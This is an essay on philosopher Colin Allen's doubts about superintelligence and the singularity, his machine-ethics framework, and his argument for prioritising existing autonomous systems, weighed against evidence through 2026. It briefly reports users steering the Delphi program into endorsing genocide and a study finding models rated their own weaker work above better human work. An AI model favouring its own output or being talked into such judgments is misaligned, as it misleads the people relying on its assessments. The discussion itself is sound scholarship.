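# Colin Allen's Skepticism about Superintelligence and the Singularity

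## Colin Allen, Moral Machines and the ideas in dispute

Colin Allen is a philosopher of cognitive science who co-wrote *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009), an early book on building moral decision-making into computers and robots, with the ethicist Wendell Wallach. He doubts that machines will overtake human intelligence any time soon. He also thinks the autonomous systems people already use, or soon will, get too little attention compared with speculation about the far future.

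### From animal minds to machine ethics

Allen earned his doctorate at UCLA in 1989 and is best known for his work on animals. *Species of Mind* (1997), which he wrote with the biologist Marc Bekoff, is about cognitive ethology, the study of animals' minds through their natural behavior. As a graduate student he also took courses in artificial intelligence and wrote software, just as neural networks were coming back into favor.

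Allen arrived at machine ethics more or less by chance. In the Carnegie Council's 2022 podcast *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines with Colin Allen*, he recalls that an AI journal invited him to write about anything he liked because of software he had written for teaching logic. He had come across a remark by one of the founders of AI, which he can no longer find, that the field needed philosophers to explain how to build machines that act ethically. Very little work existed on the question. Allen did not consider himself an ethicist, so he brought in Gary Varner, who was one, and with Jason Zinser they published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" in 2000. In it, they ask whether a computer could carry out the calculations that an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's seems to demand.

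It also proposes a Moral Turing Test, which Allen, Wallach and Smit describe in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006). An interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with every clue to identity removed. The machine fails if the interrogator can identify it more often than by chance. Allen and his co-authors recognized that a machine that passes may still not be good enough, because people often behave badly themselves.

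Allen taught at Texas A&M, Indiana and Pittsburgh before moving in 2023 to UC Santa Barbara, where he is a Distinguished Professor and chairs the philosophy department. Machine ethics makes up a small part of his publications, and the singularity an even smaller part. He wrote a newspaper column in 2011 and two short commentaries in 2012 (one with Wallach) on papers by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro. He has kept up with the subject, and Ford's interview *Colin Allen* (2025) covers whether AI could surpass humans in moral reasoning.

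### Autonomy and sensitivity

*Moral Machines* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) is about artificial moral agents (AMAs), machines or programs that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. Wallach and Allen call the autonomous software of their day "ethically blind" because it makes decisions without explicit moral reasoning. They chart possible improvements on two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations.

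Autonomy here means acting without direct human supervision. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition reserve the word for a self-aware being's freedom to act on its own reasons, and some of them disliked the book's usage. Allen answers in the Carnegie Council podcast that machines now act in the world without anyone checking each decision. Nobody would leave a small child unsupervised like that for long, and he thinks the problem is real whatever it is called. Sensitivity is the degree to which a system can detect morally relevant features of its situation and use them in choosing what to do.

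Operational morality is low on both axes, and designers decide in advance what counts as acceptable behavior. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 interview, Allen explains that this suits machines with few options in fairly closed environments, because the designers can foresee what the machine will encounter. In more open environments they can't, so the machine needs some limited capacity of its own to assess what is morally at stake and respond. This is functional morality, which covers the broad middle of the chart. Full moral agency is in the far corner, high on both axes. It is comparable to the moral agency of an adult human and includes responsibility for one's acts. Allen does not intend sharp boundaries between these regions.

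A machine can have much autonomy and little moral sensitivity, or the reverse. An autopilot flies for hours with little supervision but has almost no moral sensitivity. A program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas may have considerable moral sensitivity but no autonomy, because the doctor decides. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* argues that doctors may grow uncomfortable overruling such a program when a lawyer could later obtain the computer's records. The program would then make the decisions in practice, even though its code had not changed.

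Allen and Wallach disagree about whether machines can ever become full moral agents, and Wallach is the more doubtful. In the Carnegie Council podcast, Wallach says that *Moral Machines* kept to what they could both accept, which he now counts among the book's greatest failings. He describes Allen as a functionalist, roughly someone who thinks that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. On his account, Allen therefore expects full moral agency in machines to be possible in principle. So Allen's skepticism about the singularity does not come from a belief that machines cannot have minds.

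### The refused card

Allen's favorite example of ethical blindness happened to him. As Allen and colleagues tell it, he drove from Texas to California and did not try to use a particular credit card until he was close to the Pacific. The fuel pump rejected it. At the next station he got a message to take the card to the cashier, but he telephoned the card company instead. Its central computer had flagged the account because he had tried to use the card almost 2,000 miles from home with no purchases along the way. A human agent listened to his story and removed the flag.

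The three authors admit that a tank of fuel seldom has great moral importance, but they are interested in the kind of decision the computer made. In *Wise machines?* (2011), Allen and Wallach return to card software and list what it lacks. It has no information about how a refusal affects the customer's welfare, cannot detect that this information is missing, has no way of finding it out, and has no conception of why any of this might matter. On the chart, such software sits well along the autonomy axis, because it decides on millions of payments a minute, and close to zero on sensitivity.

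Designers could improve the system while staying within operational morality, for example by programming it never to refuse a small fuel purchase on an account in good standing. That would have helped Allen, but it would not help a customer buying medicine unless the designers had planned for that case too.

For functional morality the software itself has to take account of the harm. A simple rule shows the difference (the notation is only an illustration and is not Allen's). Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the company's loss if it is, and *H* the harm that a refusal does to an honest customer. Ethically blind software refuses whenever *p* × *L* passes some fixed threshold. Software with a little functional morality refuses only when

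*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Suppose the fuel costs $60 and the chance of fraud is 30 percent, so approval carries an expected loss of $18. If an honest customer has a second card and refusal would only annoy him, with *H* at $5, the expected harm of refusing is $3.50 and the software should refuse. If he would be stranded at night, and *H* is more like $200, the expected harm is $140 and the software should approve. Nearly all the difficulty lies in estimating *H*. The software would need information about where the customer is and what he is buying. It would also need to detect when it has too little information, and have some way to ask him for more.

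None of this makes the machine understand why a stranded driver matters, but functional morality does not require it to. In a review of *Moral Machines*, Beavers (2009) quotes the book's view that, for practical design work, "functional equivalence of behavior is all that can possibly matter."

The card company might not need a more moral machine if it employed more people. Peter Danielson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that its stress on autonomy tilts the discussion toward autonomous solutions. Elevators avoid trolley-style dilemmas because their shafts keep people off the track, and surgical robots are acceptable in hospitals because a surgeon controls them throughout. The objection fits the card example fairly well, since a person on the telephone did solve Allen's problem. It is weaker against the book's example of the 2003 power blackout in the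 United States, when control software began shutting down power plants and left people almost no time to step in.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

The inequality above is a small example of top-down design, in which the builder starts from an explicit moral theory or set of rules and writes software that conforms to it. The rules might come from utilitarianism, Kant or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Allen sees openness as the advantage of this approach, because people can read the machine's moral commitments in its rules and use those rules to explain a decision afterwards. But it is hard to write rules specific enough to apply unambiguously in every situation, and some rules require more information than any machine could gather and process. A strict utilitarian program, for example, would have to trace the consequences of each act without end.

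Danielson thinks the book gives up on top-down design too early. He points to the computer scientists Pereira and Saptawijaya, who in 2007 started from judgments about trolley cases that very different populations share. They then programmed a principle that fits those judgments, the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects of a good act but forbids them as the means to it. Their program can give reasons that people understand. It is a fair counterexample to any claim that top-down design never works, though trolley cases are much simpler than most real situations.

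Bottom-up design starts without a theory. The system learns acceptable behavior from examples, as a child does, or the builder lets many variants compete and keeps the best. Such systems can respond to new situations with limited information, but once they grow complex, it is often unclear why they acted as they did. Allen later gave the example of Delphi, a program that learned from human moral judgments and judged situations users typed in on the website of the Allen Institute for AI (no connection with Colin Allen). In the Carnegie Council podcast, he reports that Delphi condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, and that users could get it to accept genocide by specifying that the genocide would save enough lives.

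He and Wallach favor a hybrid in which a trained layer reacts quickly and a slower process checks the results against explicit principles, retraining the fast layer when something has gone wrong. They compare this to Aristotle's account of virtue, in which a person acquires good habits by practice and corrects them by reflection. In the card system, the fast layer would approve or refuse within a second, and the slower one would review the refusals that had left honest customers stranded. Allen concedes that building a machine able to reform its own principles is a very hard problem, and may be the point where the project becomes science fiction.

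### The singularity and related ideas

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines become more intelligent than people and then advance in ways we cannot foresee. Three writers did most to shape the idea. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an improved successor, which could build a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay and stressed how little anyone could foresee beyond the event. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that it would happen in 2045, largely by extending the exponential growth of computing power.

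Allen and Wallach had forecasts like Kurzweil's in mind. In a passage from their book that Wallach (2010) read to an audience, they mention predictions that human-level computers will arrive between about 2020 and 2050. They say these predictions rest on the assumptions that the mind works by computation and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, will hold for decades.

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. It could arrive gradually, without an intelligence explosion, so a person can doubt the singularity and still expect superintelligence eventually. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a powerful AI designed so that its goals remain beneficial to humans as it improves itself. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. In the journal *Philosophy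 of AI*, John Hawthorne and his co-authors reduce the case that AI poses such a risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity.

Kurzweil would accept the first of these premises and reject the second. WGBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) divides views of the singularity into optimistic and pessimistic ones. Kurzweil belongs with the optimists, who expect real artificial intelligence to help end disease and lengthen life. The pessimists expect machines of similar power and fear the result. Allen's best-known remarks are directed at the optimists. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) said he was skeptical about the singularity when writing about technologists who thought it imminent, some of whom also assumed that the machines would be friendly. He replied that friendly AI would take considerable scientific progress,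 and a pessimist could fully agree.

In 2006, Allen and colleagues briefly addressed the pessimists' fear, writing that advanced robots would not enslave or exterminate us and that humans have always adapted to their technology. Past adaptation is weak support for their prediction, since the pessimists fear a technology that would be cleverer than the people adapting to it.

### The timing claim and the priority claim

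Allen's view contains a forecast and a judgment about where attention should go, and it is easy to run them together.

The timing claim, which events can support or refute, is that superintelligence is not near. Allen and Wallach suspected in 2011 that the singularity, if it came at all, would come "well beyond our lifetimes". They did not say that it was impossible, and they thought no sound argument from first principles could settle the matter.

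The priority claim is that present and near-term systems deserve more attention than they get compared with speculative futures. The passage Wallach read aloud describes the number of articles on building moral decision-making into machines as a drop in the bucket compared with the flood of writing about speculative scenarios. Allen said in 2010 that he wanted to stay with what was likely to happen in the next decade or so. Whether he was right depends on how much harm existing systems do, how few people are working on it, and how much anyone can usefully do in advance about machines that do not exist yet. The claim does not require everyone to stop thinking about the far future. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who are much more worried about superintelligence than Allen is, also discuss near-term problems in the same chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011).

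Allen could be right about when superintelligence will arrive and wrong about what to work on now, or the reverse. If superintelligence is eighty years away, but making it safe will take seventy years of research and hardly anyone has begun, then he is right about timing and his advice on priorities could still be bad. If it is ten years away, but a thousand able people are already working on its dangers and almost nobody is studying the software used to deny people loans and hospital treatment, then he is badly wrong about timing, and the next person to take up AI ethics might still do more good by following his advice.

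## Why Allen doubts that a singularity is near

Allen claimed twice in 2011, briefly each time, that a singularity was not near. The New York Times ran his column "The Future of Moral Machines" on Christmas Day, according to Moral Machines (2012), the blog he kept with Wallach. In "Wise machines?", an article from the same year about computers and education, Allen and Wallach put any singularity "well beyond our lifetimes". Neither piece contains a model or a probability. Both give reasons to think the forecasters had left something out, and as of late 2026 some of those reasons look much stronger than others.

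### Computing power and the computational mind

The forecasters Allen had in mind base their predictions on computing power doubling every 18 months. At that rate, it would double ten times in the fifteen years from his column to December 2026, a roughly thousandfold increase. Allen disputes what people infer from this growth, not the growth itself. A thousand times the power lets a chess program look further ahead, but it doesn't help with a task that nobody knows how to program. Predicting intelligence from computing power also requires the premise that intelligence is fundamentally computation, which Allen thinks many believers in the singularity simply assume.

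A related difficulty, raised in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, is that an exponential curve of intelligence needs a vertical axis that ranks every mind from less to more intelligent. If no such ranking exists, whatever is growing exponentially can't be intelligence. Intelligence has no natural unit like the operations per second used to measure computing power.

Allen also doubted the premise on scientific grounds. In older AI, a program applied explicit rules to discrete symbols, each with a fixed meaning. His column lists newer fields that challenge this picture of the mind, including dynamical systems theory, statistical learning theory and molecular neuroscience. Researchers in these fields study brain, body and surroundings as one system. A common example is a baseball outfielder, who reaches a fly ball by running so that it seems to rise at a steady rate, rather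 than by calculating where it will land. Allen concluded that rules for manipulating fixed symbols cannot capture the flexibility of intelligent behavior. If so, more computing power would make such programs faster without giving them that flexibility.

One reader, Art Allen (no relation), replied that skepticism alone does not refute Kurzweil. He added that Kurzweil also expected people to become more intelligent by merging with their tools, and he saw the first signs of this in Wikipedia and Google. Superhuman intelligence could then arrive without anyone building a mind from scratch. Colin Allen did not answer this point in the discussion.

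Later developments have weakened this part of Allen's case. From the late 2010s, developers found that one family of neural networks, the transformers, improved fairly steadily as they trained it with more computing power and more text. Extra computing power did produce more ability once they had a suitable method. Allen was right that the old symbolic programs would not develop such abilities. Transformers instead learn statistical patterns, and their representation of a word changes with its context. But they run on ordinary digital computers and learned most of what they can do from text, without a body, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that flexible intelligence has to grow out of physical action in the world.

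Allen partly anticipated this. In the same passage, he grants that the newer sciences had improved computer simulations of intelligent agents, and he tells doubters to "ask Siri", Apple's voice assistant. In the Carnegie Council conversation of 2022, he recalls that *Moral Machines* described the poor state of speech recognition, and that Apple added Siri to the iPhone within about 18 months, sooner than he would have predicted for a mass-market product. (The gap was actually more than two years, since Siri reached the iPhone in October 2011.)

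Allen still hardly used Siri, because it made so many errors. He thinks people get better results from it by changing how they speak, often without noticing. A friend once told him that a Google drawing game, in which a neural network guessed what the player was sketching, got better as she used it. The game had shown her examples of drawings that the network classified correctly, and she began to draw like them, while the network learned nothing during play. So some apparent progress in machines comes from users adapting to them. This is a good reason to distrust demonstrations, but a weaker reason to distrust results that do not depend on a cooperative user, such as a mathematical proof that passes a computer check.

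### Judgment without general principles

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, known for moral particularism, also replied to the column. Particularism is the view that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Allen had opened the column by saying that machines able to follow moral principles seemed a remote prospect. Dancy thought that following principles was the wrong goal, because a machine needs to respond appropriately to new and complicated situations, and people don't do that by following principles.

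Allen gives the example of negligence. He says that no general criteria settle whether an act was negligent, but people who understand the concept can tell case by case. The Third Restatement of Torts, a standard summary of American law on civil wrongs, therefore leaves the matter to the jury.

Allen agreed with most of this. He quoted two sentences lost from the column in editing, in which he suggests that ethical theories mainly help people evaluate actions afterwards. He treats "Maximize overall well-being" as a rule of thumb that points to something that mattered before and might matter again. In his view, no higher principle decides between such rules when they conflict. He also agreed that the difficulty extends well beyond morality, and gave this as one reason AI enthusiasts were too optimistic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the human range of abilities.

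Allen argues that good judgment depends on small differences between situations, and that no general rule tells anyone which differences matter, so programmers cannot write the rules down. Since general intelligence needs this kind of judgment in every area of life, he concludes that it must be a long way off. This last step is weak because it assumes that programmers have to write the rules. Dancy himself suggested that neural networks might instead learn from cases under guidance, as children do, and that engineers might then copy the finished skill from one machine to another, which nobody can do with people. Allen and Wallach had approvingly discussed the affinity between particularism and neural networks in their book, so Allen had the materials for this objection to his own pessimism.

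Another reader, Monica Anderson, described a system that her company was training on raw text, one byte at a time, with no built-in model of language. Allen answered that software engineering and peer review would test such ideas. Developers built the language models of the 2020s on much the same general plan as Anderson's system.

Allen at first thought Dancy was saying that nobody should try to build machines with subtle judgment, but Dancy explained that he had meant only machines that follow principles. Allen then asked how far a more rule-bound system might get, and compared the problem to the board game Go. The best programs of 2011 played like strong amateurs, and he called it an open question whether existing methods could match the best human players. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo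 combined search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against itself, so for Go at least, learning from cases was enough to produce the judgment that nobody could write down.

By 2022 Allen's argument had shifted to how narrow such systems were. Programmers had given AlphaGo the rules and decided that its inputs should represent the positions of white and black pieces, whereas a child has to learn what a piece is. AlphaGo could not learn chess, but a child can learn both games and apply lessons from one to the other. Allen said that if he knew Wallach to be a careless chess player, he would expect him to be careless at Go too. He slightly overstated what the later versions could do, because he thought they had learned the rules for themselves. DeepMind also gave the rules to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and MuZero, in 2019, was the first in the series to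 learn without being given them.

The complaint about narrowness was fair in 2022 but is much less so now that a single language model can write software, prove theorems and explain the rules of Go. But every game of Go has a winner, which gives the program a clear signal about which judgments were good. A machine judging negligence gets no comparable signal, so Go results are weak evidence about the moral judgment that Dancy and Allen were discussing.

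### Relevance and the limits of knowledge

Allen and Wallach's 2011 article is mostly about wisdom, which they take to include knowing how much you do not know. They connect wisdom with the frame problem, the problem of working out which of the things you know are relevant to a task. Even knowledge about camels could be relevant to planning a trip to Mars, because the crew will have to conserve water for a very long time and camels are good at this.

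Checking everything would take too long. A machine that knows a million facts and can check a thousand of them a second (the numbers are only an illustration) would get through the list in about 17 minutes. But camels matter to the trip only in combination with the water supply, so the machine also has to check pairs of facts. There are about 500 billion pairs, and checking them would take nearly 16 years. A rule such as "ignore animals when planning space travel" would save that time, but it would also make the machine overlook the camels.

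People cope partly through emotion. Allen and Wallach retell the neurologist Antonio Damasio's story of a patient with above-average intelligence whose brain damage had left him with very few emotions. The patient deliberated for several minutes over two dates for his next appointment, could not choose, and accepted the one Damasio picked. Most people have some feeling for how little such a choice matters, so they stop thinking about it.

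The article's main example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Watson did gauge its own confidence. It ranked its three best candidate answers and tried to buzz in only if the top one passed a threshold. The biostatistician Stephanie Kovalchik found that it was wrong only 10 percent of the time when it tried to buzz in. On the 26 clues where its top answer fell below the threshold, that answer would have been right almost 20 percent of the time, and she concluded that Watson could have been a bit more confident. Her figures seem to support the cautious threshold at least as well. A wrong answer in *Jeopardy!* loses as much money as a right one earns, so guessing on all 26 would have meant about 5 gains and 21 losses.

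Watson could estimate fairly well when it was likely to be wrong. Allen and Wallach thought this fell far short of wisdom, because a quiz show is a closed world in which somebody already knows each answer and one mistake doesn't affect the next question. A researcher has to find information, some of it contradictory, and decide when a little more effort might be worthwhile.

They also borrow a test from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He imagined giving the quiz machine Watson clues to Sherlock Holmes's companion, the first head of IBM, the junior discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the machine itself. Every answer is "Watson", and he thought the machine would notice nothing odd. A current language model given all four clues in one conversation would almost certainly remark on the repeated answer.

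Allen made similar complaints about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He said in the Carnegie Council conversation that when left to run, it rambled, lost track of its earlier output and contradicted itself without being able to recognize that it had. The Guardian had published an article supposedly written by GPT-3, but editors had combined several outputs and rearranged them. Unlike a human author, GPT-3 could not edit its own writing. Allen also said in Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that AI "has no idea what it knows".

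Allen's work on early humans gave him a more specific idea of what AI lacked. He thinks that good working memory may depend less on how many items a mind can hold than on how well it stays on a task and returns to it after an interruption. Stone Age remains from two million years ago suggest to him that our ancestors could already do this for hours. An ordinary computer switches between jobs but keeps them separate, whereas a person may notice that an interruption bears on the job he had put aside. Allen considers this a key element of general intelligence, and in 2022 he thought nobody knew how to implement it fully.

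In *Engineered wisdom for learning machines* (2022), Allen and his postdoctoral colleague Brett Karlan call the arrival of AGI "anyone's guess", though they remain skeptical that it is imminent. They open with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's neural network had processed more driving images than any human driver could see in a lifetime, but it never recognized the pedestrian, a woman walking her bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk.

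Ford interviewed Allen in August 2025, soon after Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They discussed that result alongside Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They also discussed whether AI could stay coherent across much larger context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and how people can update their beliefs in ways that the language models of the time could not.

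### The evidence of late 2026

The evidence against Allen's doubts is strongest in mathematics. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse", an analyst writing as djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Also in December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

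Finding a proof like that requires picking out a few relevant facts from an enormous literature, and one undetected contradiction would ruin the proof. So in mathematics, machines now handle relevance well enough, whether or not the frame problem has been solved as a philosophical problem. Allen's remark about inconsistencies is also out of date there. Goodhart's law gives little reason to discount these results, because an open problem has no known answer that developers could train a model toward.

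The evidence on ordinary work is more mixed. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). These figures suggest that Allen's doubts about sustained work are quickly becoming harder to defend, though the best model still fell short on more than half the projects.

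The best support for what remains of Allen's case comes from "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" by the research group Epoch AI (November 2026). Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

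This is very close to what Allen and Wallach said was missing in 2011. A model that stops at its first attempt has misjudged when more effort would help, and one that rates its own weaker work above better work has misjudged its limits. The evidence comes from one organization's tasks, judged by its own demanding standard, so it should not be given too much weight. Still, the same generation of models that settles famous problems in mathematics has trouble telling which of its findings matter, and that combination is hard to place on a single scale of intelligence.

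### What Allen does not claim

Allen's reasons for doubting that a singularity is near are not arguments that machines cannot think. In 2011, he and Wallach left open whether engineers could ever give machines the qualities of a wise counselor. Talking to Wallach in 2022, Allen praised younger philosophers such as his former student Cameron Buckner for studying what particular systems can and cannot do. He contrasted this with relying on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that no program understands anything merely by manipulating symbols.

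Allen also accepted Wallach's account of how the two of them differ. He said he is "not a full techno-optimist" and does not expect quick solutions, but is more optimistic than Wallach. He suspects there is less to the higher capacities behind moral judgment than Wallach thinks, but admits that nobody understands them well enough to build them.

Allen's complaint that singularity forecasters treat intelligence as computation is compatible with his functionalism. Functionalists care only about what a system does, but that might include continuous interaction with a body and its surroundings, which running a program might or might not reproduce. So Allen can accept that machines could have minds and still doubt that faster computers will provide them.

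Some of what Allen says about machines has no bearing on how near a singularity is. He and Wallach call Watson a bore with "no interest in any of the facts" it produces, and they say that teaching it to detect repeated answers would not change this. They may be right, and Claude may likewise have no interest in invariant subspaces. But I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, whether or not it finds the work interesting.

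### How far away

In 2011, Allen and Wallach made one prediction with a definite time frame. They said that critical thinking, innovation and wisdom needed skills beyond the answers that computers were likely to give in the coming decade. They were broadly right about the period to 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Their longer forecast is more doubtful. Some philosophers think that human-level machine intelligence has already arrived. Leiter Reports' *"Artificial Intelligence" and cognate topics* names Eddy Chen and David Danks, who argue this with two colleagues from machine learning and linguistics. They write that the machines Alan Turing envisioned "have finally arrived", in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expects a similar milestone soon. Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028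 a 65% shot" (November 2026) reports his provisional estimate for a system that can do roughly what people can typically do with their minds.

"Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens within the century. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of prediction.

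Part of the disagreement comes from using different milestones. Legg's minimal AGI is a lower bar than beating strong professionals in every such job, so both could be right. Neither milestone is a singularity, which would also require machines to keep improving beyond our ability to predict them. A defender of Allen can say that this further step might take a very long time.

But "well beyond our lifetimes" is a strong claim. Allen finished his doctorate in 1989, so the phrase most naturally means after the middle of this century. The panel's dates leave little time before then in which very capable machines could work on their successors, but Legg's leave decades. The panel's medians look too early because they leave out the possibility that the milestone comes after 2100 or never. However, the panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results, and some of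 its members would presumably give earlier dates now.

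## Why Allen puts existing autonomous systems first

Allen never sets out the priority claim as a formal argument. Pieced together from his own writing and his work with Wallach, it goes roughly like this:

1. Computers and robots already make decisions that affect people, and nobody checks each one.
2. Some of these decisions do harm.
3. Engineers can reduce the harm by building in limited moral safeguards, using methods they have or will soon have.
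4. Writers and researchers give far more attention to remote scenarios than to these systems.
5. So existing systems, and those just around the corner, should get more attention than they do.

Only the word "remote" in the fourth step depends on when superintelligence might arrive.

### Support for the steps

In October 2008 a letter writer in the New York Times argued that computers are not superintelligent and merely count very fast for their human masters. On their blog, Wallach and Allen (2008) called this a false dichotomy, because a machine can be far from superintelligent and still make many decisions on its own.

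In 2006, Allen and colleagues pointed out that industrial robots had already injured and killed people, and that a search engine might collect private data without the user's knowledge. In "Wise machines?", Allen and Wallach discuss three fears about intelligent machines. They call the fear of a machine uprising and the fear for the machines' own psyches "futuristic in the extreme". They take more seriously the fear that machines will dehumanize us, and give the familiar example of a clerk who would like to help but says the computer won't allow it. Their evidence for dehumanization is mostly anecdotal, and they admit that nobody can run a controlled experiment on a whole society.

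The third step has weaker support. In the same month as the letter, Wallach and Allen rated six strategies for keeping robots from doing harm. They gave "extremely low" odds to keeping machines out of situations with unpredictable consequences, and thought it was too late to keep weapons away from them. They gave "moderate" odds to programming in rules or a single moral principle. They called teaching a robot the way one teaches a child "promising", but thought it would need a few technological breakthroughs. They did think rules could successfully restrict robots in very limited settings, where they expected most machines of the next five to ten years to work, so the known methods were good enough for a start but not for much more.

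They support the claim about attention with the "drop in the proverbial bucket" passage that Wallach read aloud. It comes from the opening of the book's last chapter, which also has invented headlines about robots demanding civil rights and an avatar bombing a virtual resort. The passage gives no count of articles. It also compares speculative writing only with work on moral decision-making in machines, leaving out the safety engineers and product lawyers who were already working on existing systems. The imbalance was probably real in 2009, but research on biased algorithms, privacy and self-driving cars has since grown greatly.

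### Who pays when a safer machine kills

The book's discussion of liability best illustrates why Allen puts existing systems first. Allen and Wallach write that autonomous machines will not attempt a global takeover any time soon, but that they already cause harm and someone has to be held responsible for it. Allen posted these pages in his 2011 online discussion, along with a puzzle from Peter Norvig of Google. Norvig imagined that half the cars on American highways drove themselves and that deaths fell from about 42,000 a year to 31,000. He asked whether the companies selling the cars would be rewarded or would face ten thousand lawsuits.

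The figure of ten thousand makes sense if the remaining human drivers are as dangerous as before. They would then cause 21,000 deaths a year, half the old total, and self-driving cars would cause the other 10,000. (This ignores collisions between the two.) The self-driving cars would kill fewer than half as many people as the cars they replaced, saving 11,000 lives a year. But nobody could identify the people saved, while the families of the 10,000 killed would know which company made the car.

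Allen and Wallach compare this to a drug that reduces deaths from heart disease but kills some patients through side effects. They expected existing law and insurance to protect robot makers from frivolous suits, much as they protect drug companies. But they also expected manufacturers to stress how hard it is to assign blame, favor no-fault insurance, and perhaps seek a legal status for machines similar to the one corporations have. Blame is hard to assign when many people have built the parts of a system. Investigators, for example, needed much time and money to trace the 1986 Challenger disaster to small rubber seals.

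An engineer in the discussion, MikkiT, replied that corporate lawyers and public relations consultants, not philosophers, would make all these decisions. Allen agreed that the courts would probably settle liability first, but complained that lawyers were paying more attention to whether robots could be persons than to the more pressing question of liability.

Norvig's example shows why it might matter to work on such a question early. If lawsuits keep the safer cars off the road, thousands of people will die unnecessarily, but if companies escape liability altogether, they have less reason to make the cars even safer. The example also complicates the claim that existing systems do harm, since a machine that kills 10,000 people a year may be a great improvement on what it replaced.

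### The predicted catastrophe

*Moral Machines* predicts that within the next few years "there will be a catastrophic incident" because a computer system made a decision independent of human oversight (p. 4, quoted by Beavers). On their blog, Wallach and Allen wrote that such a disaster was only a matter of time. They mentioned a semiautonomous cannon that had killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 in October 2007, though accounts differ on whether software or a mechanical fault was to blame.

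The best candidate from the next few years is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones down by almost a thousand points. Most of the loss reversed within the hour and nobody died, so "catastrophic" seems too strong. The word fits the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, much better. In each, flight-control software acted on readings from one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. Pilots were in the cockpit, but the software acted without their command, and Boeing had not told pilots about it before the first crash.

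The prediction was right about the kind of accident, but the accident came after about a decade rather than "a few years". Boeing could have prevented the crashes with a second sensor and honest training manuals, without building a machine with moral sensitivity.

Wallach later made a much broader prediction on his own. In Carnegie Council's *A Dangerous Master* (2015), he expects social disruptions, economic crises and personal tragedies from new technologies to increase dramatically over 20 years, and hopes people will act to prove him wrong. This prediction is harder to check because he does not say how to count these events.

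### Balance or distraction

Someone can want more work on existing systems without thinking that talk of superintelligence is harmful. Others make the stronger claim that it is harmful because it distracts people. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

Allen's writing mostly supports the weaker view. In his closing remarks to the 2011 discussion, he says he has tried to stay within five to ten years. He says people should of course think about both near and far concerns, and that he is "just trying to redress the balance".

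Allen comes closest to the stronger view in a story he told in the same remarks. At a meeting a couple of years earlier, some applied ethicists lamented that they had completely missed the issues raised by implanting many embryos at once, a practice that became notorious in 2009 when an American woman gave birth to octuplets. The ethicists had all been thinking about human cloning, which was still science fiction. Allen thought people interested in robot rights risked the same mistake.

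This is a claim about distraction, but it concerns how a small group of experts spent their time. The story is also persuasive partly because human cloning still hasn't happened. A philosopher who decided in 2011 to ignore machines that could write essays and software on request would have missed a technology that arrived eleven years later.

Allen's later remarks do not go much further. In 2022, Pittwire's *We're asking the wrong questions about AI* quoted him as seeing "a lot of credulousness and not enough skepticism" about AI. The journalist, not Allen, brings up predictions of an AI uprising. Wallach is also fairly mild. His editorial *The Conscience Of The Machine* grants that futurology is full of illuminating thought experiments but finds much of it highly speculative.

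### Responsibility and the people around the machine

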